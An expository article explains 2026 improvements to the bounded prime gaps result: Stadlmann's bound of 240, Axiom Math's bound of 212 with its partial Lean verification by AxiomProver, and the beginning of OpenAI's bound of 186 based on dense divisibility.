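Every modulus comes from two points of the support, since the sieve weight is the square of a sum over divisors. If both points lie in the inner region, the modulus is at most $x^{1/2}$ and the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem applies. Otherwise, at least one point lies in the band. Its coordinates add up to at least $1/4$, and the large ones contribute at most $b$, so the small ones contribute at least $1/4-b$. Each small coordinate stands for a divisor of size at most $x^\delta$, so the prime factors of that divisor are also at most $x^\delta$.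 The modulus therefore has a smooth factor of at least $x^{1/4-b}$. If $b=0.15$, for example, this factor is at least $x^{0.1}$.

Stadlmann limits the total of the large coordinates, whereas the older approach limited each coordinate separately. A point in the band may have one coordinate of 0.15, about seven times what Polymath's version allowed at level 0.51. The modulus as a whole is no longer smooth, but a large part of it is.

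A rough calculation suggests why a thin band was enough. Stretching the support by 1.2% in every direction, from a total of 0.25 to the final proof's 0.253, also raises the ratio by 1.2%. The best ratio grows roughly like $\log k$, so going from 50 members to 49 lowers it by about 0.5%. Polymath8b had passed the test for $k=50$ with 0.1% to spare, which leaves a shortfall of about 0.4% for $k=49$. The calculation ignores the caps, which remove part of the 1.2% gain, but it shows that they could remove more than half of it and the proof would still work.

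### Why the older theorems did not apply

A modulus built from one point in each region can have no divisors between $x^{0.103}$ and $x^{0.15}$. For example, the inner point may contribute a single prime of size $x^{0.25}$, and the outer point a prime of size $x^{0.15}$ and many small primes whose product is $x^{0.103}$. The small primes alone give divisors up to $x^{0.103}$, and any divisor that includes one of the two big primes is at least $x^{0.15}$.

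Polymath's theorems cover densely divisible moduli, which have a divisor between $x^{-\delta}R$ and $R$ for every $R$ from 1 up to the modulus itself. With $\delta=0.028$, the gap between $x^{0.103}$ and $x^{0.15}$ is too wide to meet this condition. Stadlmann's 2023 theorem requires smooth moduli, and a number with a prime factor of $x^{0.25}$ is far from smooth. She therefore needed new versions of Polymath's theorems and her own.

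The proofs of these theorems use much less than the theorems assume. They first break the primes up into simpler sequences, which consist of products $mn$ with $n$ of size about $x^\gamma$ and $m$ of size about $x^{1-\gamma}$. Number theorists sort these products into types:

- **Type I:** the variable $n$ runs through all the whole numbers in some range, with weights that vary smoothly.
- **Type II:** neither variable has to be this regular, but $\gamma$ must not be too far from 1/2.
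- **Type III:** the products contain three smoothly weighted variables and one other.

For Types I and II, the proofs begin by writing the modulus as $qr$, with $r$ slightly smaller than $x^\gamma$. If $\gamma=0.45$ in the example above, we can multiply the two big primes to get $x^{0.40}$, then multiply by small primes until the product is just below $x^{0.45}$. The missing divisors between $x^{0.103}$ and $x^{0.15}$ do not matter for this step.

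Stadlmann worked out which divisors each proof uses, and she had to change some of the arguments. In the older proofs, a common factor of two moduli appears midway through, and the size of a later divisor depends on it. She fixed that size in advance. Elsewhere, the q-van der Corput process required another divisor of a convenient size, so she used a simpler bound from the same Polymath paper. That bound may be weaker, but it needs no further factorization.

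The result is five estimates with explicit conditions on the modulus. Three of them require the modulus to have one divisor in a certain range, one requires two, and the estimate based on Stadlmann's 2023 paper requires three. This part of the paper is hard to check by itself because the original proofs take up more than 50 pages and Stadlmann lists only her changes to them.

The newer estimates also fix one whole number $a$ and use its remainder for every modulus, while the sieve needs remainders that change with the divisors. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem avoids this problem because it allows the worst remainder for each modulus. Stadlmann followed Polymath and averaged the error over a large set of values of $a$ in which every remainder the sieve needs appears often enough. The averaging increases the error bound by a factor of some power of $\log x$, but the estimates can reduce it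 by any power of $\log x$ one chooses, so the error stays small.

### The parameters

The final proof is simpler than the general strategy. Instead of an inner region without caps and a band with caps, Stadlmann used one region with the same caps everywhere. She set

$$k=49,\qquad \delta=0.028,\qquad \varepsilon=0.0075,\qquad A=0.253.$$

The support consists of all points with

$$t_1+\cdots+t_{49}<A+\varepsilon=0.2605,$$

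whose large coordinates, those above 0.028, add up to at most 0.15 if there are one or two of them and at most 0.17 if there are three or more.

This leaves out part of the Bombieri–Vinogradov region, such as the points with a coordinate of 0.2. As a result, no modulus in the final proof has a prime factor above $x^{0.15}$, although the general method allows factors up to about $x^{0.25}$. The loss is probably small because a coordinate above 0.15 is rare. The 49 coordinates share a total of 0.2605, an average of about 0.005 each.

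The number $\varepsilon$ comes from Polymath8b's enlargement of the support, and Stadlmann drops the same kind of squared term from the prime count. In every pair of points that remains, the exponents of the 48 divisors that matter add up to at most $A-\varepsilon=0.2455$ for one point and at most $A+\varepsilon=0.2605$ for the other. The largest modulus is therefore about

$$x^{0.2455+0.2605}=x^{0.506}.$$

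On the same scale, Polymath8b used 0.24 and 0.26, which add up to 0.5, so Stadlmann's support is barely larger. The main change is the increase in the smaller number from 0.24 to 0.2455. This number limits the region over which the integrals $J_i$ count primes, so raising it leaves fewer primes out of the count.

The value of $\delta$ could not be much larger, although a larger value would free more coordinates from the cap. The divisors used in the estimates must lie in windows at least $x^\delta$ wide, and the estimates allow only windows of limited width. With Stadlmann's other choices, the strictest condition allows $\delta$ up to about 0.0285.

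### Checking the factorizations by hand

Each modulus comes from two points, and the large coordinates of each point add up to at most 0.17, so the large divisors of the modulus have a product of at most $x^{0.34}$. Only moduli above about $x^{1/2}$ need the new estimates. The rest of such a modulus is a product of small primes and is at least $x^{0.16}$.

These small primes make it easy to build a divisor of a prescribed size. Suppose we want one between $x^{0.42}$ and $x^{0.45}$. We start with the product of all the large divisors, which is at most $x^{0.34}$, and multiply by the small primes one at a time. Each step raises the exponent by less than 0.028, and the range is 0.03 wide, so no step can skip it. Since the whole modulus is larger than $x^{0.45}$, one of the products must lie in the range.

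This argument works whenever the large divisors fit below the upper end of the window. Each estimate therefore limits their total size, and the table gives these limits for Stadlmann's parameters. By symmetry, Type II products need checking only for $\gamma$ up to 1/2.

| Products | Estimate adapted from | Divisors needed | Limit on the large divisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | Baker and Irving | 1 | 0.38 |
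| Type II, $\gamma$ above 0.454 | Polymath | 1 | 0.454 |
| Type II, $\gamma$ from 0.423 to 0.454 | Polymath | 2 | 0.423 |
| Type II, $\gamma$ from 0.40 to 0.423 | Stadlmann | 3 | 0.32, plus 0.07 in a second group |
| Type III | Polymath | 1 | 0.38 |

In four of the five rows the limit exceeds 0.34, so all the large divisors fit into one group and there is nothing more to check.

The exception is the estimate from Stadlmann's earlier paper. For $\gamma=0.4$ and a modulus of $x^{0.506}$, it requires the modulus to have a divisor $r$ near $x^{0.4}$, $r$ to have a divisor near $x^{0.376}$, and the quotient of the modulus by $r$ to have a divisor near $x^{0.094}$. This is possible if the large divisors can be split into two groups, one with exponents adding up to at most 0.32 and the other with exponents adding up to at most 0.07.

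If one of the two points has at most two large coordinates, its cap is 0.15. The total is then at most 0.15 + 0.17 = 0.32, and everything fits into the first, larger group. If both points have at least three large coordinates, the total can reach 0.34, which is too much for that group. Three or more coordinates with a sum of at most 0.17 must include one of at most 0.057. That coordinate is larger than 0.028, because it counts as large. Moving it to the second group leaves at most 0.312 in the first, and both groups are within their limits.

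This explains why the cap is lower for one or two large coordinates. If the cap were 0.17 in every case, each point could have two coordinates of 0.085. The four coordinates would total 0.34, which is too much for the bigger group, and none of them is small enough for the smaller one.

The caps must also be compatible with one another, because one step in constructing the weights makes some coordinates smaller, and a coordinate that falls below $\delta$ no longer counts as large. The point must then satisfy the cap for the smaller number of large coordinates. Stadlmann ensures this by letting the cap rise by at most $\delta$ for each additional large coordinate, and the increase from 0.15 to 0.17 is within the allowed 0.028.

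### Why she could use the primes directly

When the estimates do not cover every sequence that makes up the primes, number theorists can replace the primes with a minorant, a function that is at most 1 at primes and at most 0 at all other numbers, and that is easier to count by remainder. The minorant gives a lower bound for the number of primes but misses some of them. Baker and Irving had introduced minorants into this problem, using Harman's sieve.

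Stadlmann's general theorem allows for a minorant, but her proof of 240 does not use one because her Type II estimates reach down to $\gamma=0.4$, which is just far enough. If they stopped at a higher value $\xi$, they would not cover some products of five primes, each larger than $x^{1-2\xi}$, and the proof would have to subtract those products. At $\xi=0.4$, each prime would be larger than $x^{1/5}$, so their product would be larger than $x$ and outside the range.

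Avoiding a minorant also kept the enlarged support simple. Dropping the squared term is safe with the primes themselves but not with a minorant, which can be negative. Stadlmann's minorant can be as low as $-24$, so her general theorem includes an extra integral, multiplied by 24. The proof of 240 does not need this integral because it uses the primes themselves.

### Integrating in 49 variables

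It remained to find a function $F$ on the support for which the ratio exceeds 1. As Maynard and Polymath had done, Stadlmann chose a list of symmetric polynomials $G_1,\dots,G_l$ and looked for the best combination

$$F=c_1G_1+\cdots+c_lG_l.$$

The integrals of all products of two polynomials $G_iG_j$ form a matrix $M_1$, and the corresponding integrals for the prime count form a matrix $M_2$. If $c$ is the row of coefficients, the ratio is

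$$\frac{c\,M_2\,c^T}{c\,M_1\,c^T}.$$

The largest eigenvalue of $M_2M_1^{-1}$ indicates how large the ratio can become, and its eigenvector gives the coefficients to use. A computer finds both approximately. Stadlmann then rounded the coefficients to fractions and recomputed the ratio in exact arithmetic. Rounding errors in the search cannot invalidate the proof, because any coefficients that give a ratio above 1 are enough.

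Small errors in the matrix entries quickly lead to wrong results, so Stadlmann needed exact integrals over an awkwardly shaped 49-dimensional region. Mathematica could take ten minutes or more to integrate one polynomial in only ten variables, and the time seemed to grow exponentially with the number of variables, which made it impractical for 49.

She replaced the integration with algebra on lists of coefficients. Take the simplest case, the area of the region where $t_1$ and $t_2$ lie between 0 and $\delta$ and add up to at most 1. If $\delta$ is at most 1/2, the second condition has no effect and the area is $\delta^2$. If $\delta$ is between 1/2 and 1, the condition cuts off a corner and the area is

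$$-\tfrac12+2\delta-\delta^2.$$

In both cases the integral is a polynomial in $\delta$, and the computer only has to store its coefficients. The same is true with more variables and with a polynomial integrand. The coefficients depend on the whole-number part of $1/\delta$, because that number determines which corners the condition cuts off.

Stadlmann found a recursion that produces the coefficients for $k$ variables from those for $k-1$. The recursion works for regions where the coordinates are all small or all large. For regions with both, she multiplied a matrix on one side by the coefficients for the small coordinates and on the other by those for the large ones. Integrals over the full support are sums of such pieces, so the program computes them by multiplying matrices instead of integrating.

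The caps limit the number of different pieces. Since each large coordinate exceeds 0.028 and they add up to at most 0.17, a point can have at most six of them. There are 13,983,816 ways to choose which six of the 49 coordinates are large, but $F$ is symmetric, so all these choices give the same integral.

Even so, the matrices were very large, and the program took days to run and used a great deal of memory. Stadlmann could not use polynomials of as high a degree as Polymath8b, which had gone up to degree 27 to reach 246. For the proof of 240, her paper gives the maximum degree as 21 in the introduction and 19 in the section on the computation. The discrepancy does not affect the argument, but it leaves unclear which calculation produced the final result.

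For $k=49$ the program found coefficients with a ratio above 1, which proves DHL[49,2] and therefore $H_1\le 240$. Stadlmann does not give the coefficients or the ratio in the paper, but she promised to upload the code once she had added comments. Until then, anyone who wants to check the last inequality has to write their own program.

### A proof without AI

*陶哲轩：假如AI早来20年，张益唐还在刷盘子* (梦晨, 2026), the most detailed account, reports that Stadlmann used no AI tools for the mathematics, the code or the writing. It also reports Maynard's view that computation is one of her strengths and was the key to this result. The article is not reliable on every point, since it gives Axiom Math's bound as 220 instead of 212. But theHigherGeometer also described her improvement as "AI-free" on the day of the companies' announcements, and her paper does not mention AI.

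### How much room the method had left

The details of the proof support Stadlmann's description of it as a proof of concept. Raising the degree of the polynomials cannot make the result worse, because the larger collection includes the smaller one. Nobody can tell how much it would help without doing the computation.

The support could also be larger. Her general theorem allows several layers, each with its own caps. Points with a smaller total produce smaller moduli, for which the estimates are less demanding, so the caps in the inner layers could be looser. For the proof of 240 she used a single layer and chose caps she could check by hand. She also described how to find nearly optimal caps by computer, by testing whether the large coordinates of sample points on a fine grid can be divided into groups that satisfy the conditions.

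Stadlmann used moduli only up to $x^{0.506}$. The 2023 theorem reaches $x^{0.525}$ for smooth moduli, but one cannot simply use that figure here, because the relaxed estimates become stricter as the moduli grow. Beyond a certain point they also require a minorant, which loses some of the primes. Finding the best bound would require weighing these losses against the larger support.

Stadlmann wrote that she had developed the general theorems to prove better bounds. Anyone with more computing power could now apply her theorems with better parameters in a larger calculation.

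## Axiom Math's bound of 212, built on Stadlmann's method

Axiom Math carried out such a calculation within three days. On 3 September 2026 Charton and colleagues proved DHL[45,2] and applied it to an admissible 45-tuple of diameter 212, which begins 0, 2, 12, 14 and ends 206, 210, 212. This gives $H_1\le 212$. They describe their work as an optimization of Stadlmann's method, based on numerical experiments on a computing cluster. An appendix to their paper lists the results they reused, specialized or strengthened in nine entries, each citing a result from Stadlmann's preprint.

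### A larger support

Like Stadlmann, the Axiom team used a single region with caps on the large coordinates. The table compares their choices with Stadlmann's, with divisors measured against $x$.

| Quantity | Stadlmann | Axiom Math |
|---|---|---|
| Tuple size $k$ | 49 | 45 |
| $A$ | 0.253 | 0.257 |
| $\varepsilon$ | 0.0075 | 0.008 |
| Largest modulus | $x^{0.506}$ | $x^{0.514}$ |
| $\delta$, above which a coordinate is large | 0.028 | 0.0164 |
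| Cap for one large coordinate | 0.15 | 0.1554 |
| Highest cap | 0.17 | 0.2162 |
| Most large coordinates possible | 6 | 13 |

The main gain comes from raising $A$. By the same rough calculation as for Stadlmann's proof, a total of 0.257 raises the ratio by about 2.8%, while going from 50 members to 45 lowers it by about 2.7%. With Polymath8b's 0.1% margin, the ratio is just high enough for 45 members, provided that the caps lower it very little.

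One of the Type II conditions requires $3A+\delta$ to stay below 0.7875, so raising $A$ by 0.001 lowers the limit on $\delta$ by 0.003. With a smaller $\delta$, more coordinates count as large and fall under the caps. The Axiom team compensated by loosening the caps, which rise in ten steps with the number of large coordinates. But looser caps allow the large divisors of a modulus to make up more of it, and Stadlmann's check by hand no longer works.

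### Which divisors each estimate needs

Charton and colleagues list three changes to Stadlmann's argument. The first is to state each estimate in terms of the divisors that its proof uses. They credit this reformulation to Stadlmann and say they apply it to all five estimates. For the estimate adapted from her 2023 paper, they keep the exact windows for all three divisors instead of replacing them with a simpler condition.

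These windows and the inequalities that limit the size of the modulus are the same as in Stadlmann's preprint, so the first change adds little new number theory. It matters because the other two changes depend on the exact windows.

### Fitting the large divisors into groups

The second change let the team use the looser caps. As in Stadlmann's proof, the large divisors of each modulus must fit into groups of limited size. The estimate from Stadlmann's 2023 paper has four groups, and their limits depend on the size of the modulus. With Axiom's parameters and Type II products at $\gamma=0.4$, the limits are approximately as follows.

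| Modulus | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^{0.500}$ | 0.367 | 0.100 | 0.016 | 0 |
| $x^{0.514}$ | 0.311 | 0.086 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

As the modulus grows, the limits for the first two groups fall and those for the last two rise. Stadlmann's limits of 0.32 and 0.07 were worst-case values, chosen to work for every size of modulus and every $\gamma$. The worst-case limits for Axiom's parameters add up to only about 0.37, while the large divisors can add up to 0.432. But the worst cases for different groups do not occur together, and for any one size and $\gamma$ the four limits add up to at least 0.48.

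The divisors may not fit even when the groups have enough total room, because no divisor can be split between groups. Suppose each of the two points behind a modulus has one large coordinate of 0.1554. At $x^{0.514}$, neither coordinate fits into any of the last three groups, so both must go into the first. Their sum is 0.3108, just under the first group's limit of 0.3112. The cap for a single large coordinate could therefore be at most half that limit, or 0.1556.

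Each point can have up to 13 large coordinates, which gives far too many cases to check by hand. There are also infinitely many possible sizes, so testing sample points is not a proof unless it also accounts for the points in between. The Axiom team treated the possible sizes as a region bounded by linear inequalities and had a computer cut it into cells. One fixed way of sorting the divisors works throughout each cell.

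The computer proves this by adding inequalities. For example, suppose two large coordinates satisfy $y_2\le y_1$ and $y_1+y_2\le 0.1588$, the cap for two. Adding the inequalities gives $2y_2\le 0.1588$, so $y_2$ is at most 0.0794 and fits into the second group in the lower row of the table. A certificate for a cell records which inequalities to add and how many times. Anyone can check the certificate using exact fractions, without repeating the search.

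The numbers of large coordinates at the two points can form 91 pairs, from 1 and 1 to 13 and 13, and each pair must satisfy five conditions. Charton and colleagues report that all 455 checks succeeded and left no cell uncovered.

### Moduli near the square root

The third change concerns a thin range of moduli just below $x^{1/2}$. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem covers moduli only up to $x^{1/2}$ divided by some power of $\log x$, so Stadlmann had extended the grouping condition slightly below $x^{1/2}$ to cover the rest. But the limit she printed for the fourth group is negative in that range, which no group can meet, since even an empty one has a total of 0.

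The Axiom team divided the moduli into four ranges.

| Size of the modulus | Argument |
|---|---|
| Below $x^{1/2}$ by at least a certain power of $\log x$ | Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem |
| Below $x^{1/2}$ by less than that | The grouping for $x^{1/2}$, slightly adjusted |
| Exactly $x^{1/2}$ (at most one modulus) | The grouping that the support provides |
| Above $x^{1/2}$ | Stadlmann's estimates |

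In the second range, the team returned to the exact windows for the divisors. These include a tiny fixed margin that the simplified limits omit, so the fourth limit does not become negative immediately below $x^{1/2}$. The range of exponents this margin has to cover shrinks towards zero as $x$ grows, so the same grouping still works for all sufficiently large $x$.

This change fills a small gap in the written argument but doesn't lower the bound. The same repair should work for the proof of 240, which uses the same windows.

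### A ratio of 4.00438

The team still had to find a function $F$ that passes the ratio test. They combined 846 basic polynomials of degree at most 21 and evaluated the integrals as exact fractions. To do this, they cut the support into pieces on which an elementary formula applies. For example, the integral of $z_1z_2$ over the region where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are non-negative and add up to at most 1 is 1/24. Every other integral reduces to a finite sum of such fractions.

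With divisors measured against $R$, so that the ratio must exceed 4, the result was

$$4.00438409833\ldots$$

This is only 0.11% above the threshold, about the same margin as Polymath8b had for 246. The weighted average number of primes per shift therefore approaches about 1.0011 as $x$ grows.

A thin margin is enough because any average above 1 forces some shift to contain two primes, and the exact fractions rule out rounding errors. The sieve's error terms affect the average at any given $x$, but they shrink towards zero, so for large enough $x$ they are smaller than the margin. A smaller margin may require a larger $x$, but the theorem does not specify where the close pairs of primes begin.

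The margin is so small that an incorrect cap or integral could invalidate the proof if it changed the ratio by a fifth of a percent. The paper doesn't print the 846 coefficients, so a reader cannot recompute the ratio from it alone.

Some numbers in the draft also do not match its table of parameters. One passage uses 0.2565 for $A$ and 0.0179 for $\delta$, which give the same value of $3A+\delta$ as those in the table. Another mentions only two caps, 0.155 and 0.17, arranged in the same way as Stadlmann's. These numbers are probably left over from earlier stages of the search. They do not affect the argument, which relies on the values in the table.

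### Who or what did the work

The paper has nine human authors: François Charton, Letong Hong, Kenny Lau, Ken Ono, Guillaume Remy, Ho Chung Siu, Ashvin Swaminathan, Jesse Thorner and Yunzhou Xie. In her preprint, Stadlmann thanks Thorner and three other mathematicians for their support and helpful conversations.

Press accounts gave Axiom's AI system, AxiomProver, a larger role than the paper did. 新智元 reported that, according to Axiom, AxiomProver had lowered the bound to 212. In the paper, Charton and colleagues write that they optimized the method themselves, and they mention AxiomProver only in a short appendix. According to the appendix, AxiomProver worked autonomously from specifications in ordinary language and produced a Lean proof that the bound follows from certain assumptions.

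Those assumptions include most of the difficult mathematics:

- the five estimates for Type I, II and III products
- a version of the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem
- the decomposition of the primes into these products
- the ratio of 4.00438, which the team verified separately

Lean therefore checked that the bound follows from the estimates, but it did not check the estimates. If one of them were wrong, the Lean proof would still be valid but would not establish the bound. The paper doesn't say whether AI also helped write the search programs or choose the parameters, so the published evidence doesn't fully support the press claim.

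AxiomProver had already produced complete proofs on its own. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* describes it as a team of AI agents. The system solved 8 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, by the end of the contest and the other 4 in the following days. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the company said five leading journals had accepted proofs produced by its technology, though humans had written the articles.

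### The Lean proof of 246

The company's Lean proof of the bound of 246 dates from August 2026, shortly before Stadlmann's preprint. Aanegola and colleagues also put most of Maynard's paper into Lean, including his bound of 600. The project page lists 42 contributors: 34 engineers, six other mathematicians and two principal investigators. Two of the engineers also contributed as mathematicians.

The mathematicians first wrote a blueprint of about 150 pages that breaks the proof into very small steps. Each lemma has one conclusion and lists the results it uses, all of which must come earlier in the blueprint. AxiomProver then wrote the Lean proofs, building on existing Lean libraries. People reviewed the code and used the company's software to organize it into a library.

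The blueprint assumes only the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, far less than the later Lean proof of 212 does. The project also includes the numerical part of the proof, which the proof of 212 takes as given.

The earlier project probably helped with the new bound, although the evidence is indirect. Eight of the 212 paper's nine authors had worked on the project, and they thank many of its other contributors. They already knew the sieve argument in detail, and Stadlmann's version follows the same outline with a different support. But the project did not cover the estimates beyond $x^{1/2}$, and the 212 paper does not cite the Lean library as a source.

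### How much room was left

On the day of the announcement, theHigherGeometer suggested that Stadlmann's improvement from 246 to 240 was so small because the novelty was in the technique. Axiom's result supports this, since Stadlmann's method lowered the bound by a further 28 without a new kind of estimate. Stadlmann had expected polynomials of higher degree to help, but the Axiom team stayed within the maximum degree of 21 that she gives in her introduction and got most of the improvement from better parameters.

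Axiom's team did not exhaust the method. The condition on $3A+\delta$ allows a positive $\delta$ only when $A$ is below 0.2625, which corresponds to moduli of $x^{0.525}$. This is also the level Stadlmann reached for smooth moduli in 2023. Her proof of 240 used an exponent 0.006 above 1/2, and Axiom's used one 0.014 above, a little over half of the available 0.025. Going further would require a smaller $\delta$, so the caps would apply to more coordinates. The team also did not use two options in Stadlmann's general theorem: several layers with different caps, and a prime minorant.

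The next step would have been to prove DHL[44,2]. Removing the last member of Axiom's tuple leaves an admissible 44-tuple of diameter 210, so the bound would have fallen to 210 or lower. By the same rough estimate, the ratio would have dropped by about 0.6%, but the team had only 0.11% to spare. They would have needed a larger support or better polynomials to close the gap. OpenAI's bound of 186 would still have beaten 210 the same day.

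## OpenAI's bound of 186 and the other bounds of that autumn

OpenAI's bound of 186 follows from DHL[40,2]. The proof, which the company attributes to GPT-6 Astra, uses moduli beyond $x^{1/2}$, as Stadlmann's and Axiom Math's proofs do. The available estimates for such moduli require them to factor conveniently, and the usual condition is dense divisibility. Stadlmann chose a support whose moduli did not meet this condition, then showed that the estimates hold under a weaker one. OpenAI instead kept dense divisibility and found a larger support whose moduli satisfy it.

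OpenAI published the proof together with the model. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, announces two results on prime gaps, one for the smallest gaps and one for the largest.

### Dense divisibility

A densely divisible number has no wide gaps between its divisors. A whole number $m$ is singly $Y$-densely divisible if, for every $U$ from 1 to $Ym$, it has a divisor between $U/Y$ and $U$. For example, 42 is singly 2-densely divisible because its divisors are 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 14, 21 and 42, and each one after 1 is at most twice the one before. Every $Y$-smooth number is $Y$-densely divisible, but not every $Y$-densely divisible number is $Y$-smooth. The number 42 is not 2-smooth, because its prime factors 3 and 7 are greater than 2.

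Some proofs split the modulus into two factors and then split one of those factors again, so they need a doubly densely divisible modulus. For every target $U$, we can write such a number as $uv$ with $v$ between $U/Y$ and $U$, and we can choose which of $u$ and $v$ will be singly densely divisible. With $Y=2$, 42 is not doubly densely divisible. For the target 5, $v$ would have to be 3, the only divisor of 42 between 2.5 and 5, but 3 is not singly densely divisible because its only divisors, 1 and 3, differ by more than a factor of 2.

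A triply densely divisible number can be split into two factors so that both are singly densely divisible, or so that whichever one we choose is doubly densely divisible. Stadlmann's 2023 estimate requires this because its proof splits the modulus into two factors and then splits each factor again.

Checking these definitions directly is laborious. OpenAI uses a test by Sarajian and Weingartner that looks at one prime factor at a time. Let $Q$ be a number that is not divisible by the square of any prime, and write $Q_{<p}$ for the product of its prime factors below $p$. If every prime factor $p$ above $Y$ satisfies

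$$p^3\le Y\,Q_{<p},$$

then $Q$ is triply densely divisible. With $p^2$ in place of $p^3$ the test guarantees double dense divisibility, and with $p$ it guarantees single. A large prime factor is therefore acceptable if the smaller ones have a large enough product.

For example, let $Y=10$ and start with 210 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7. We multiply 210 by one larger prime $p$ and compare a power of $p$ with 10 × 210 = 2,100.

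| Dense divisibility of $210p$ | Test | Primes above 10 that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Single | $p\le 2{,}100$ | 11 to 2,099 |
| Double | $p^2\le 2{,}100$ | 11 to 43 |
| Triple | $p^3\le 2{,}100$ | 11 only |

### What each kind of modulus allows

OpenAI sets $Y=x^\delta$ for a small positive $\delta$. A larger $\delta$ makes dense divisibility easier to satisfy, but the estimates require a smaller $\delta$ as the moduli grow. The table gives the limits for primes, which follow from the conditions in OpenAI's paper.

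| Dense divisibility | Upper limit on the modulus, for very small $\delta$ | Upper limit on $\delta$ for moduli up to $x^{0.51}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Single | $x^{0.5185}$ | 0.0153 |
| Double | $x^{0.5214}$ | 0.0200 |
| Triple | $x^{0.5250}$ | 0.0225 |

Triple dense divisibility is the hardest condition to satisfy, but it allows the largest moduli. OpenAI's proof counts primes using moduli up to about $x^{0.5242}$, and only the triple estimate covers those near the top of this range. For those moduli, $\delta$ must be below about 0.0012, which is very strict, so the proof divides the moduli into ranges and uses looser conditions for the smaller ones.

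### Two divisors that make up for each other

Each modulus comes from two points of the support. Let $D$ and $E$ be the products of the divisors at those points. Apart from a negligible factor, the modulus is their least common multiple, $Q$. The sieve pairs every allowed $D$ with every allowed $E$, so we can restrict $D$ and $E$ separately, but we cannot choose $E$ to suit a particular $D$.

Polymath dealt with this by requiring both to be smooth, which excludes many useful divisors. OpenAI found weaker conditions, because small primes in $E$ can make up for a shortage of them in $D$, and vice versa.

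Let $Y=10$, $D=66=2\times3\times11$ and $E=455=5\times7\times13$. Neither $D$ nor $E$ is 10-smooth. The triple test for the prime 11 compares $11^3=1{,}331$ with ten times the product of the smaller primes. In $D$ alone, that figure is only $10\times6=60$, so 11 fails. The least common multiple of $D$ and $E$, 30,030, also includes the primes 5 and 7, which raise the figure to 2,100, so 11 passes. The prime 13 passes too, since $13^3=2{,}197$ is less than $10\times2{,}310$. The least common multiple is therefore triply densely divisible.

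To guarantee this for every pair, OpenAI splits $p^3$ into two factors, $f(p)$ and $g(p)$, neither of which decreases as $p$ grows. One factor goes into a condition on $D$ and the other into a condition on $E$. Write $D_{\ge p}$ for the product of the prime factors of $D$ that are at least $p$, and similarly for $E$ and $Q$. The conditions are

$$f(p)\,D_{\ge p}\le L_D\quad\text{and}\quad g(p)\le L_E$$

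for every prime factor $p$ of $D$ above $Y$, and

$$g(p)\,E_{\ge p}\le L_E\quad\text{and}\quad f(p)\le L_D$$

for every prime factor $p$ of $E$ above $Y$. The limits $L_D$ and $L_E$ are fixed in advance, with a product of at most $XY$. Here $X$ is the lower end of the range of moduli under consideration.

These conditions imply that every $Q$ above $X$ is triply densely divisible. The argument takes only a few lines:

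1. Let $p$ be a prime factor of $Q$ above $Y$, and suppose that it divides $D$. Then $f(p)D_{\ge p}\le L_D$.
2. If $E$ has a prime factor of at least $p$, let $q$ be the smallest one. Then $E_{\ge p}=E_{\ge q}$, and $g(p)\le g(q)$, so $g(p)E_{\ge p}\le g(q)E_{\ge q}\le L_E$.
3. If $E$ has no such factor, then $E_{\ge p}=1$, and the condition $g(p)\le L_E$ gives the same inequality.
4. Multiplying the inequalities for $D$ and $E$ gives $p^3D_{\ge p}E_{\ge p}\le L_DL_E\le XY$.
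5. Every prime factor of $Q$ divides $D$ or $E$, so $Q_{\ge p}\le D_{\ge p}E_{\ge p}$. Therefore $p^3Q_{\ge p}\le XY<QY$.
6. Dividing by $Q_{\ge p}$ leaves $p^3<Y\,Q_{<p}$, which is the triple test.

If $p$ divides $E$ instead, the same steps work with the roles of $D$ and $E$ exchanged.

In the example, we can split $p^3$ equally, so that $f(p)=g(p)=p^{3/2}$. Then $f(11)\times 11$ is about 401 and $g(13)\times 13$ is about 609, so we can take $L_D=402$ and $L_E=610$. Their product is 245,220, which allows $X=24{,}522$. Since 30,030 is greater than $X$, the argument applies.

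The split need not be equal. In the final proof, $D$ takes $p^{3/2}$ for the smaller primes, but its share stops growing at a fixed cap and $E$ takes the rest. OpenAI chose the cap as part of the numerical search.

### How the support differs from Stadlmann's

Stadlmann's caps depend only on the sizes of the $k$ divisors, while OpenAI's support also depends on the prime factors of each divisor. A divisor of size $x^{0.05}$ may be a single prime or a product of many small primes, and these affect the modulus very differently. OpenAI can restrict the first case without restricting the second.

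Stadlmann's method, in turn, can handle moduli that OpenAI excludes. One example is the modulus described earlier that has no divisor between $x^{0.103}$ and $x^{0.15}$. It is not densely divisible for the values of $\delta$ that OpenAI uses. Neither method's support contains the other's, so the bound of 186 is not a recalculation of the bound of 240 with better parameters.

### Completing the square

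Like Polymath8b, OpenAI gains by giving up part of the prime count. For each position $i$ in the tuple, the proof uses three sums over divisors:

- $A$, the full sum, whose square is the weight of $n$. Its divisor products go up to $x^{0.2743}$.
- $B_0$, a smaller sum that leaves out the $i$th divisor. Its products go up to $x^{0.2499}$.
- $B_1$, a slightly larger version of $B_0$ with products up to $x^{0.251}$.

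If $n+h_i$ is prime, its only divisor in range is 1, so $B_0$ and $B_1$ can both serve as approximations to $A$. One can rewrite the weight as

$$A^2=2AB_0-B_0^2+(A-B_0)^2.$$

Leaving out the last term is the same step as Polymath8b's inequality $(a+b)^2\ge a^2+2ab$, with $A=a+b$ and $B_0=a$.

Multiplying two sums adds the exponents of their divisors, which gives the largest modulus for each product.

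| Product | Largest modulus | What the proof uses |
|---|---|---|
| $A^2$ | $x^{0.5486}$ | Counting whole numbers |
| $AB_0$ | $x^{0.5242}$ | Estimates for primes and densely divisible moduli |
| $B_0^2$ | $x^{0.4998}$ | Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem |
| $AB_1$ | $x^{0.5253}$ | A prime minorant |
| $B_1^2$ | $x^{0.502}$ | Estimates for primes and the minorant, with doubly densely divisible moduli |

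As in Polymath8b's proof, the whole of $A^2$ matters only for the total weight, so its large moduli cause no difficulty.

### Recovering part of what Polymath8b gave up

OpenAI also recovers some of the discarded square. Let $T=A-B_0$ be the part of $A$ that $B_0$ misses, and let $C=B_1-B_0$. Since $(T-C)^2$ is never negative,

$$T^2\ge 2TC-C^2.$$

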